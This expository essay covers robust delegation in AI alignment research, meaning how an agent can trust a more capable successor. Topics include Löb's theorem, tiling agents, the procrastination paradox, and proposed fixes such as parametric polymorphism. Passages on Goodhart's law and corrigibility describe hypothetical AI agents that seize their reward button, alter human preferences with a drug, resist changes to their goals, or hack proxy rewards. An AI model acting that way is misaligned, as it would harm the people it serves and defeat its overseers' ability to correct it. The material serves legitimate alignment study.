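# Trusting a more capable successor: robust delegation after tiling agents and the turn to scalable oversight

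## What problem did robust delegation name?

Robust delegation is the problem of how a limited agent can get a more capable agent to reliably pursue the limited agent's goals. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a program or a company. The limited agent usually comes first and helps make the other, so researchers call them the initial agent and the successor. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, trains or turns into, and that acts after it. The term "robust delegation" is used in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and comes mostly from researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

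Economists know a milder version as the principal-agent problem, in which an owner hires a manager whose interests differ from the owner's. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe robust delegation as a special case with an odd split of power. The initial agent holds all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor holds it in another, because it is far more intelligent. They compare this to royal succession, or to founding an organisation that should keep its purpose over time.

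"Embedded Agency" traces the difficulty to two facts. An agent may not fully understand its own goals, so it may be unable to write a specification of them for its successor. Delegation is also useful only if the successor has some autonomy and learns things the first agent does not know. Besides the risk that a successor is malicious, nobody can yet say exactly what it would mean for one not to be.

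### Why the first agent cannot look ahead

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit several features, including a chess search engine on a single chip, massively parallel hardware and a strong emphasis on extending the search along selected lines. The builders did not play at Kasparov's level. If they could have predicted the machine's move in every position, they could have beaten him themselves.

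According to Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection*, the programmers were willing to switch the program on because they had reasoned about how it searched the tree of possible games. This gave them a well-justified but abstract belief that its moves would aim at winning and do so effectively, though they didn't know which moves it would make. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a smarter agent's reliability without being able to predict its particular actions. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict the behaviour of smarter-than-human agents.

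Anyone with enough paper could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its computations by hand, as a reader objects in a comment under Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vinge's Principle*. Doing so would mean running Deep Blue very slowly. A designer has to approve a design before it meets the positions that matter, and one who first worked out the answer to all of them would have nothing left to delegate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same point about agents in general in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. If a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way.

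In formal work, this becomes a rule about which statements the parent may rely on. The parent may not rely on "In this position the successor will move the rook", but it may rely on "Every action that the successor takes will be one that it has shown to serve the goal", because the second statement mentions the action only as a variable. In Yudkowsky's formulation, the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, the parts of a formula that stand for "every" and "some".

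Chess makes the problem look easier than it is, though, because the rules fully define winning and Deep Blue could use its skill only to play. Soares and Fallenstein contrast two military machines to show what changes when the successor has more freedom to act. Existing verification techniques could help ensure that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running an entire war would be different, because it could devise strategies its makers had never considered.

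The standard theory of rational choice offers little help. It assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are, and has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if such an agent knows its future self will act rationally, it knows the exact policy that its future self will follow. This removes the gap in intelligence that made the problem interesting. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why early work instead studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act on proofs alone, but proof seemed the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Proof-based agents face the Löbian obstacle, which keeps a consistent agent from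 trusting everything that a successor with the same proof system would prove.

### One agent over time

The chess argument also applies to a single agent and its later self. Someone who drives to an unfamiliar city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to a later self who will see the streets. A program that rewrites its own code, or merely learns for many years, delegates to its later self in the same way.

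The October 2017 forum post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* describes robust delegation as a problem for updateless agents, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. An agent that will only gather observations can choose a simple table of responses at the start, and its later selves can follow it blindly. But if the agent will also learn more logic and mathematics, no table it can write at the start will be enough. It has to hand control to a more powerful later self that it does not understand, yet the two must never conflict over what to do.

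Robust delegation can be described in terms of a maker and its creation or a single agent that changes. Garrabrant discussed which description is more basic in a comment under *Robust Delegation* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the forum instalment of their survey. He conceded that the text opens with agents that grow and stay stable but then talks mostly about an initial agent and a successor. He wrote that the problem seems a stretch as a fundamental part of agency when framed as choosing successors, but much more fundamental when framed as continuing to optimise stably over time. He then denied that the two differ at all, because an agent that is part of its environment has no privileged link to its future self, which is just another part of the world it can influence. He suggested that people find the cases different because they can change themselves more easily than they can clone themselves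 and alter the clone.

A program that modifies itself and a person who builds an AI system face more similar problems with trust than with goals. In the simplest case, the program can copy its goal unchanged, but the person has no file of goals to copy. Demski and Garrabrant say that the problem of giving an agent the right values arises more directly when building another agent than when modifying oneself.

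### The agenda of 2014 and the survey of 2018

MIRI's 2014 agenda had no heading for robust delegation. Soares and Fallenstein set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are actually beneficial, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early systems will contain mistakes. They put Vingean reflection under the first challenge, along with work on world-models, decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. They put value learning under the second and corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction, under the third.

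The agenda also gave a practical reason to care. It anticipated that humans might specify a generally intelligent system that would then create or become something far more capable, so the result would depend on the first system's reasoning about the second. It granted that early smarter-than-human systems could do part of the safety research, if people could trust that research enough.

The 2018 survey grouped Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility under the name "robust delegation". Its general subject is the embedded agent, which is smaller than the world it acts on and made of the same stuff. A video-game player, by contrast, sits outside the game and interacts with it only through a controller. The survey divides the subject into decision theory (how an agent should choose when it is part of the world), embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world larger than itself),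 robust delegation, and subsystem alignment (how to keep an agent's own parts from working against it).

### Tiling and trust

Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, describes agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles on a plane. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define tiling in terms of trust between "agent-moments", each of which is the agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them does not want to remove them from its later selves or successors, which means the earlier moments trust the later ones even when the available modifications would break those properties.

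Both definitions depend on which modifications are available. An agent that is content with its successor when few modifications are possible might not be when there are more. A desirable property also rarely tiles unless other properties tile with it. For example, any argument that an agent will continue to avoid harming people depends on other facts about how it reasons and decides, and those facts have to persist too.

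An agent with harmful goals would normally trust a successor that shared them, so a theorem about tiling can at most show that a good property lasts once it is there. Demski and colleagues therefore list several relations to which the idea could apply. Between an AI system and its later versions, tiling preserves safety properties. Between agents of any kind, it serves as a test of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another one is in some sense inconsistent. When a human trusts an AI system, it becomes a version of the alignment problem. They call this case perhaps even more important because it bears on which properties are worth preserving. They admit that such theorems are far from giving significant practical advice in any of these areas.

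### Goodhart's law, pointers to value, corrigibility

Much of the 2018 text deals with what happens when the successor pursues a slightly wrong goal. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

- In the regressional kind, a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on it disappoints. A basketball team chosen by height alone will play worse than the height of its members suggests.
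- In the causal kind, pushing the proxy does not move the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- In the extremal kind, hard optimisation reaches cases so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds there.
- In the adversarial kind, another agent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

These appear roughly in the order above as optimisation grows stronger. A test passed by a weak system is therefore little evidence about a strong one, which makes it hard to judge a successor by watching its less capable predecessors.

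One partial remedy is quantilization, a rule for optimising only moderately. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of actions on which the proxy's average error is at most *c*, ranks those actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks from that fraction at random. In the worst case, all the error falls within that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. If *c* is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 when the agent keeps the top tenth and 1 when it keeps the top hundredth, so the guarantee weakens as the agent selects harder. Somebody must also supply the trusted distribution. Quantilization probably does not tile either, because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the rule when it improves itself or builds something new.

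*Robust Delegation*, MIRI's web version of the text, considers whether the successor could work out the right goal by itself. It starts from an agent that earns reward when people press a button. An agent that understands its situation has a motive to seize the button, a failure known as wireheading. A better design scores each plan's expected outcome with the current evaluator, so there is no reason for tampering to score highly. But the designers must still specify what the evaluator should learn from, and an agent that correctly locates value in human preferences might find it easiest to change those preferences, for example with a drug that makes people want only the drug. The aim is a stable pointer to value, an indirect reference to what people care about that gives the agent no motive to tamper with the thing it refers to.

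The successor's task is also difficult. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to an adult trying to help a toddler, whose wishes may be incoherent, rest on mistaken beliefs about the world, and change depending on how the adult asks. As the successor becomes more capable, the agent it helps becomes less able to supervise it.

Corrigibility addresses the case where the agent's goal turns out to be wrong anyway. By default, an agent has reason to resist changes to its goals, because after a change it would no longer pursue its current ones. Researchers study a small version of this called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that penalties for deception would work, because the agent would look for behavior that the definition of deception didn't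 cover.

Research on all three topics continued outside the delegation frame. Goodhart's law became the subject of experiments on reward overoptimization, the point at which a higher score on the proxy means a worse result on the true goal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised a language model against a proxy trained on it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that as the language model moves away from its starting point, gold reward rises with the square root of the distance and then declines. The distance is measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Because the experiment tested the proxy against another model, its result applies to human judges only by analogy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement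 Learning* (2023) reports an earlier proof that no non-trivial proxy reward is guaranteed to be safe from hacking. Value learning continued in assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person while still working out what the person wants. The 2018 survey had based its toddler example on one of these, Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016. Corrigibility became a research topic of its own, with work on shutdown from Soares and colleagues in 2015 to Thornley in 2024. Demski and colleagues now recast it as the reverse of alignment, in which the AI system trusts the human enough not to interfere.

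### The early link to oversight

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, published a year before the survey's instalment, already listed informed oversight among its examples, alongside corrigibility and value learning. (An edit note says that the post first called the whole cluster "subagent alignment".) Informed oversight is the problem of how an overseer (the person, model or combination of both that judges or trains another system) can learn enough about how that system produced its output to judge the output well. The 2018 survey kept informed oversight, and MIRI's web version also named Paul Christiano's amplification proposal, which combines many copies of the small agent into a more capable one, as a way to keep the original agent's values in charge. The connection between trusting a successor and supervising it therefore predates the shift of research towards scalable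 oversight, which covers methods that aim to let people supervise AI systems on work those people cannot check directly.

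## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not trust a successor that does the same?

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the question of trusting a successor in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and at another in April 2013.

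"Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" describes an agent with a goal *G* that takes an action *b* only if it can prove that *b* achieves *G*. The paper examines whether such an agent would ever approve building a second agent that follows the same rule. This should be the easiest case of delegation, because parent and child share a goal, a standard of evidence and a set of axioms. Yet the parent cannot approve the child, although a person who looked at the two designs would do so at once.

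### Proofs, and sentences about proofs

The agent reasons in a formal theory *T*, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in *T* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. "*T* proves φ", written *T* ⊢ φ, means that some proof in *T* ends in φ. Two theories that come up often are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA covers the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

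A proof is a string of symbols, so we can encode it as a number, and checking it becomes a calculation with numbers. The language of arithmetic can therefore express "there is a number that encodes a proof of φ in *T*", which logicians abbreviate as □φ. If φ is "the bridge will hold", then □φ is about strings of symbols rather than the bridge. It also differs from *T* ⊢ φ, which is a statement we make about *T* from outside. □φ is a sentence in the language of *T*, so an agent that reasons in *T* can use it in its own proofs.

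In this notation, the agent does *b* only if *T* ⊢ *b* → *G*, where *b* → *G* means "if the agent does *b*, the goal comes about".

### The parent's argument

Suppose that the action under consideration is to build a child that also reasons in *T* and also pursues *G*. The parent needs a proof that building the child leads to *G*, and the obvious argument runs as follows:

1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that, for every action *a*, the child takes *a* only if □(*a* → *G*).
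2. It concludes that, for every action *a* the child takes, *a* → *G* is true.
3. Since the child takes the action and the action leads to *G*, the goal comes about.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also let the parent accept an outcome in which nothing important happens, so a child that finds no proof and stays idle does no harm.

The problem is the step from "there is a proof that *a* leads to *G*" to "*a* leads to *G*". If the parent had the child's actual proof, it could repeat that proof and conclude *a* → *G* itself. But it cannot predict the actions of a smarter child, so it knows only that some proof will exist. It therefore needs the general principle □φ → φ, which means that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. Logicians call the set of these sentences, one for each φ, the soundness schema of *T*.

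### Löb's theorem

The soundness schema looks harmless. Anyone who relies on PA presumably thinks that its theorems are true, and adding a sentence to that effect hardly seems reckless. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory at least as strong as PA can prove □φ → φ only in cases where it can already prove φ:

If *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability in such theories.

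- If *T* proves φ, then *T* proves □φ, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation that *T* can carry out.
- *T* proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because anyone who has a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can join them to get a proof of ψ.
- *T* proves □φ → □□φ, because *T* is strong enough to formalise the reasoning about checking proofs.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, we can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". In symbols, *T* proves *L* ↔ (□*L* → φ).

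Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. Then *T* proves each of these lines:

1. *L* → (□*L* → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines *L*.
2. □*L* → (□□*L* → □φ). *T* can check its proof of line 1, and joining proofs twice gives this line.
3. □*L* → □φ. Whenever □*L* holds, □□*L* holds too, so one can drop it from line 2.
4. □*L* → φ. The assumption leads from □φ to φ.
5. *L*. Line 4 is exactly the sentence to which *L* is equivalent.
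6. □*L*. *T* has just proved *L* and can check that proof.
7. φ. This follows from lines 4 and 6.

The argument holds for any φ, including a falsehood such as 0 = 1. A theory that contains the whole soundness schema contains □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. The theory is therefore inconsistent and proves every sentence. An agent that used it could prove *b* → *G* for any action *b*, including the worst one available. This special case is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because "If *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "*T* is consistent", and no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency.

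The parent only needs to trust proofs about the goal, but it would still approve anything if it adopted □φ → φ just for sentences of the form *a* → *G*. Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately, so if *T* contains □(*a* → *G*) → (*a* → *G*) for every action *a*, then *T* proves *a* → *G* for every action *a*.

### How much of the argument goes through without the schema

A more detailed version of the model shows that ignorance about the world does not cause the problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default course of action, called the fallback, and a clever component that the agent's designers do not fully trust, called the suggester. The suggester may propose a different action, but it must supply a formal proof that this action has at least as much expected utility as the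 fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it follows the fallback. This design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

Fallenstein and Soares then assume that the agent can work out the expected utility of a rewrite from what the new version will do after each possible observation, and that it knows the new version's fallback is at least as good as its own. Once they add the soundness schema, the proof that the rewrite is safe takes only a few lines, but it fails in plain ZFC. If they add only the part of the schema about comparisons with the fallback, Löb's theorem implies that the agent will prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make that fallback the worst policy available.

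The agent's designers believe that the theorems of *T* are true, so they can conclude that the design does at least as well as its fallback. They hold that belief as a premise outside *T*. The agent has to make the same argument about its successor inside *T*, where the premise is missing. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor has no defects and is an exact copy of the agent. Fallenstein and Soares treat even the decision to leave one's code alone as a choice of successor, so the agent has the same difficulty justifying reliance on itself a moment later.

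Despite this obstacle, proofs can still serve as a safeguard when someone other than the agent has to trust the successor. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that programs able to inspect and modify themselves should have to attach a proof to each modification, so that people can prove properties of the whole system. People outside the system can do this using whatever theory they already accept.

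### A ladder of theories

Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger theory can still prove the soundness of a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered using this to avoid the problem. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus every sentence of the form "if *T*₀ proves φ, then φ", let *T*₂ add the same for proofs in *T*₁, and so on. The axioms added at each level concern only proofs from the level below, so the self-reference in Löb's argument does not arise. Fallenstein and Soares note that all the finite levels are consistent, assuming ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

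An agent that starts with five levels reasons in *T*₅. Suppose it examines a design for a child that acts only on proofs in *T*₄. From the child's code, it proves that whenever the child takes an action *a*, *T*₄ proves *a* → *G*. Its own axioms let it infer *a* → *G* from this, so it can approve the child. By the same argument, the child can approve a successor that uses *T*₃, and the line continues through *T*₂ and *T*₁ to *T*₀, which allows five successors in total. An agent that uses *T*₀ can still act on the world, but it has no axioms with which to approve another agent that uses *T*₀. Fallenstein and Soares give an example that starts at *T*₇ and allows seven rewrites.

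The line of successors can be made longer, but it must still end. ZFC can prove that PA's theorems are true, so the last agent could still build a child that uses PA, which adds one more step. The first agent could also start with a theory *T*<sub>ω</sub> that contains the axioms of every finite level. Its child would have to use some particular *T*ₙ, after which at most *n* further steps are possible. Ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers, can number the levels of still longer hierarchies, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

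Each successor in the line can also prove less mathematics than its parent. The hydra game, which Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris described in 1982, illustrates the loss. A hydra is a branching tree. The player cuts off one head at a time, and the hydra grows new copies of the part from which the head hung. However badly the player chooses, the hydra eventually dies. For each height, PA can prove that every hydra of that height dies, but it cannot prove the single statement that hydras of every height die. PA with one added level can prove it, because it can show that PA has a proof for each height and then use the new axioms to conclude that all those proofs are right. A parent that uses PA with one added level and builds a child that uses PA therefore gives up a theorem it could have used.

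Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that Löb's theorem seems to force a child to have strictly less mathematical power than its parent. "Power" here means what a theory can prove given unlimited time. The child may still run on faster hardware or search for proofs more cleverly, and for a few generations these advantages could matter far more than a lost level. But robust delegation is meant to cover agents that keep improving, and a line of agents that loses a level each generation will eventually run out, however many it starts with. Several later constructions avoid this loss, but each has its own drawback.

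### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use the example of a button to show what goes wrong if we try to remove the obstacle by allowing the agent more trust. An agent wants the button pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

When the agent considers waiting, it reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. Because it trusts the arguments of its later self, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case and that waiting now does no harm. So it waits. The same reasoning leads it to wait at every later step, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

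This reasoning fits their formal model if pressing is the fallback, with a utility of 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next version of the agent achieves. The next version either follows its fallback or acts on a proof that another action is at least as good. Given the soundness schema, the present agent can prove that the next version will achieve at least 1. Waiting is then provably at least as good as pressing, and the suggester can supply a valid proof of this at every step.

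A theory with the full schema is inconsistent and so proves every false statement, but the same mistake also occurs in consistent theories. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers. A consistent theory can be unsound. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite series of extensions of PA proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, extra "numbers" that can't be reached by counting up from 0. A theory with only such models proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

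The button helps explain why. Suppose that agent *n* reasons in *T*ₙ and presses the button at step *n* unless *T*ₙ proves that some later agent will press it. Then *T*ₙ proves that agent *n* + 1 either presses the button or waits because *T*ₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will press it. Since *T*ₙ also proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is sound, it proves that some agent after *n* presses the button in either case, so agent *n* waits. The same argument applies to every *n*, so no agent ever presses the button, although every theory in the series proves that one will. That theorem is true in a nonstandard model, where the press happens at one of the extra "numbers", a step that the agents never reach.

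A reader's comment under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* argues that the agent has made an invalid induction. The agent has shown that each step passes the job to the next, but it has no base case, a step at which somebody must do the job. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds an end into the line, the last agent has nobody to defer to and the button gets pressed. The commenter doubted that the paradox pointed to any problem that needed solving. The comment is right about the error, but building in an end means choosing the number of steps in advance, which brings back a countdown like the one on the ladder of theories. The agents may also leave the work until the last possible moment.

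The paradox also arises only if delay doesn't reduce the value of the goal. If pressing the button one step later were worth 0.9 instead of 1, trusting the next version would guarantee the agent only 0.9 for waiting. Pressing now would be worth 1, so the argument for waiting would fail.

### Why a solution has to avoid both failures

If the agent with the button reasons in plain ZFC, without the soundness schema, it cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so it follows its fallback and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. The lack of a soundness schema prevents the agent from approving a harmless copy of itself, but also from putting off its work forever.

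This obstacle is hard to remove cleanly because in both situations the parent knows the same kind of fact about its successor, that it will act only on proofs in *T*. If that fact is enough to approve a copy that will do something useful, it is also enough to approve a copy that will wait. MIRI's web version of the 2018 survey describes a successful approach as walking a "narrow line" between two failures. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent. One that trusts its future self without reason tends to be consistent, but its conclusions are unsound and it can put tasks off indefinitely. Any proposed repair can therefore be tested on the button as well as the harmless rewrite.

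### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

The Löbian obstacle, as a theorem, depends on the agent's demand for proof. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents tile. The procrastination paradox is harder to avoid. Christiano and others devised a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, partly to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that this system runs into the paradox in almost the same form. Using probabilities therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle but leaves open when an agent should rely on its successor's judgment.

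The obstacle also depends on the strength of the agent's theory. Bak, in *On the Löbian obstacle*, objects that MIRI's researchers considered only systems as strong as PA and gave no reason for this, though the choice leads directly to the obstacle. He suggests looking at weaker systems that can prove their own consistency, and at programming languages in which every computation is certain to finish. Dan Willard constructed several systems of the first kind, but they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product, which is a serious limitation for an agent whose main task is to prove things about complicated programs. Bak offered his list as a subject for investigation and was unsure whether the agents' theory needed to prove its own consistency. His objection does establish that the obstacle applies to a particular class of theories, and that anyone who relies on it should explain why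 an agent needs a theory from that class.

The parent must also know exactly how its child decides, because it starts by proving from the child's code that the child never acts without a proof of its own. A parent that has only seen the child behave well in tests could not prove this, even if the Löbian obstacle were removed. Results in this model therefore apply to designs that somebody can read and reason about.

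Another assumption is that building a successor counts as an action like any other. One could instead divide actions into outward ones, which must achieve *G*, and inward ones, which need only preserve the agent's rule. The obstacle would then disappear, since the parent can prove from its child's code that the child keeps the rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not want to depend on this division, because an agent is part of the world it acts on. An agent forbidden to make a certain change to its own code could build a device outside itself to make that change.

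Finally, the model assumes a fixed goal, *G*, that parent and child state in the same words. The obstacle does not depend on what the goal is, and it arose again when Fallenstein and Soares replaced *G* with comparisons of expected utility. But an agent that cannot write down its goal cannot specify *G*, so the model does not address whether a successor has understood what its maker wanted.

The form of the goal does affect what an endless line of successors can achieve. A goal like "do not destroy the world" can fail only at some definite moment, and if the world is computable, a finite calculation would reveal the failure. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) showed that for goals of this kind there is an endless chain of sound theories in which each agent can approve the next. The button goal is not of this kind, because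 it can fail only over the whole of an infinite future.

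## How far did the repairs go, and why did the work stall?

Between 2013 and 2018, researchers tried several ways to let an agent approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. Some approaches changed the agent's axioms, some changed its criterion for acting, and some replaced proof with probability. A few worked when the number of successors was known, or when the agent's goal was to avoid a definite failure. By 2018, none covered the most important case, an agent that maximises expected utility and cannot predict what its successor will do.

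### An unknown number in the axioms

On the ladder of theories, every agent has a fixed level and has to build its successor one level lower. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which appeared in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, keeps all the agents in the same theory by leaving the level open. The theory *T*<sub>κ</sub> consists of Peano arithmetic plus a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number. It also has an axiom for each sentence φ:

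If κ > 0 and *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves φ, then φ[κ − 1].

To get φ[κ − 1], write κ − 1 wherever φ mentions κ.

These axioms are true for every number κ, by induction. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails and the axioms hold trivially. Now suppose that every theorem of *T*<sub>κ</sub> is true when κ is 5. If *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves φ, then φ is true when κ is 5, so φ[κ − 1] is true when κ is 6, as the axiom requires. The same step leads from any number to the next.

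If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom does allow φ to be inferred from "φ is provable", but only when κ > 0, and *T*<sub>κ</sub> cannot prove that κ > 0. If it could, then setting φ to 0 = 1 would give a proof in *T*<sub>κ</sub> of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The agents must therefore reason about κ without learning how large it is.

A parent can see from its child's code that the child acts only on proofs in *T*<sub>κ</sub>. If κ > 0, the parent can conclude that whatever the child proves holds with κ lowered by one. Each later generation lowers κ by one more. For a line of a hundred agents, an outside observer can verify all their reasoning by setting κ to any number above a hundred, but no finite number is large enough for an endless line.

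The agents would not notice the difference. The May 2014 post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* tried to extend the method, and a commenter there corrected the idea that some later agent would find that κ had run out and fail to build an equal. An agent of this type never learns anything about κ and can always build another like itself. But this also means that the line of agents would continue in the same way after the outsider's guarantee had lapsed.

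Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a related method in working software in 2015. They used HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically, and assumed that a very large infinite set exists. This assumption let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside that same logic and turn a proof that "φ is provable" into a proof of φ. An infinite series of such assumptions gave them a version of polymorphism meant for self-replacing programs. Their work showed that a machine can check this style of reasoning, but the trust still came from assumptions stronger than the logic being trusted, as on the ladder.

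### Permission to act without the theorem

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed changing what gives an agent permission to act. He illustrated the Löbian obstacle in an interview that MIRI published. In his example, he wants to build a spaceship only if he can prove that it won't blow up. The proof is tedious, so he has a program complete it, and the program reports success. Because of the obstacle, he still has to check every line himself, even though he has already proved that the program works correctly.

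An obvious patch is a rule that lets an agent do whatever *A* would permit once it has established that there is a proof of *A*. The agent still cannot infer *A*, so the rule doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. Weaver gives two cases in which this rule is not enough. In one, the agent shows that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The agent then knows that either the ship is safe or its safety is provable, but it doesn't know which, and the rule applies only when the agent has established one or the other.

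The other case concerns statements about all numbers. Let *S* be the agent's system. *S* can prove that, for each number *g*, it has a proof of "*g* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". Either *g* encodes no such proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does, in which case *S* is inconsistent and proves everything. But *S* cannot prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, because that would prove its own consistency. An agent that needed the general statement would be stuck even though it knew it could prove every instance.

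Weaver's repair uses a weaker notion than truth and a looser one than formal proof. A statement is warranted, or "assertible", if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Write W(*A*) for "*A* is warranted". His axioms include:

- *A* → W(*A*), because anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one.
- If *A*(*n*) is warranted for every *n*, then "for all *n*, *A*(*n*)" is warranted too. Formal provability lacks this property, as the example about *g* shows.
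- If *A* → *B* and *A* are both warranted, so is *B*.

He leaves out the reverse rule, W(*A*) → *A*, because accepting it would mean trusting every justification at once, including those that rely on the rule itself. He also does not apply the law of excluded middle (the principle that every statement is either true or false) to statements about warrant.

Without those two principles, the system can reason about its own warrant safely. For example, a sentence *L* may be equivalent to "*L* is not warranted". If *L* held, then by the first axiom it would be warranted, but it would also be not warranted, so the system proves that *L* is false. The reverse rule would then let the system prove that *L* is not warranted, which is equivalent to *L* and so contradicts the first result, but the system no longer has that rule.

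Under one more axiom, all of the system's other axioms are warranted. The system can then prove that each of its theorems is warranted, because proofs start from warranted axioms and each inference preserves warrant. Weaver's agents may therefore act on W(*A*) wherever they could act on *A*. When the spaceship program reports a proof, the agent concludes that "the ship won't blow up" is warranted and builds the ship. This also solves the two cases where the simpler rule failed.

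Acting on W(*A*) would be reckless if false statements could be warranted. Weaver proves that if the underlying system *S* is sound, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. Under the same assumption, it never proves that such a sentence is warranted, or that it is warranted that the sentence is warranted, and so on for any finite number of repetitions. The designers still have to assume from outside the system that *S* is sound.

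Weaver handles delegation by counting W's. Suppose that *B* is the statement that the ship is safe, and that the first agent accepts *B* with nine W's in front as permission to build the ship. It can then approve a successor that accepts at most eight. If the successor proves *B* with eight W's, that statement is provable and therefore warranted, which gives the first agent the ninth W. The successor can in turn approve an agent that accepts seven. All of these agents can reason in the same system, but each has to meet a stricter standard than its parent, so there is still a countdown, now in the number of W's.

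To make the line endless, Weaver gives the first agent κ W's, where κ is an "infinite" number found only in nonstandard models. Its successors need κ − 1, κ − 2 and so on, and never reach zero. Replacing κ with κ + 1 turns each agent into its predecessor without changing what it can prove, so all of them are equally strong. Weaver had written that such constructions probably could not avoid nonstandard numbers, and in the interview he credited Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong with a theorem that makes the point precise. When Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked what might lead to further progress, Weaver said he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism among the existing options, but felt that "something essential is missing from our current problem description."

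### Comparing the successor with its maker

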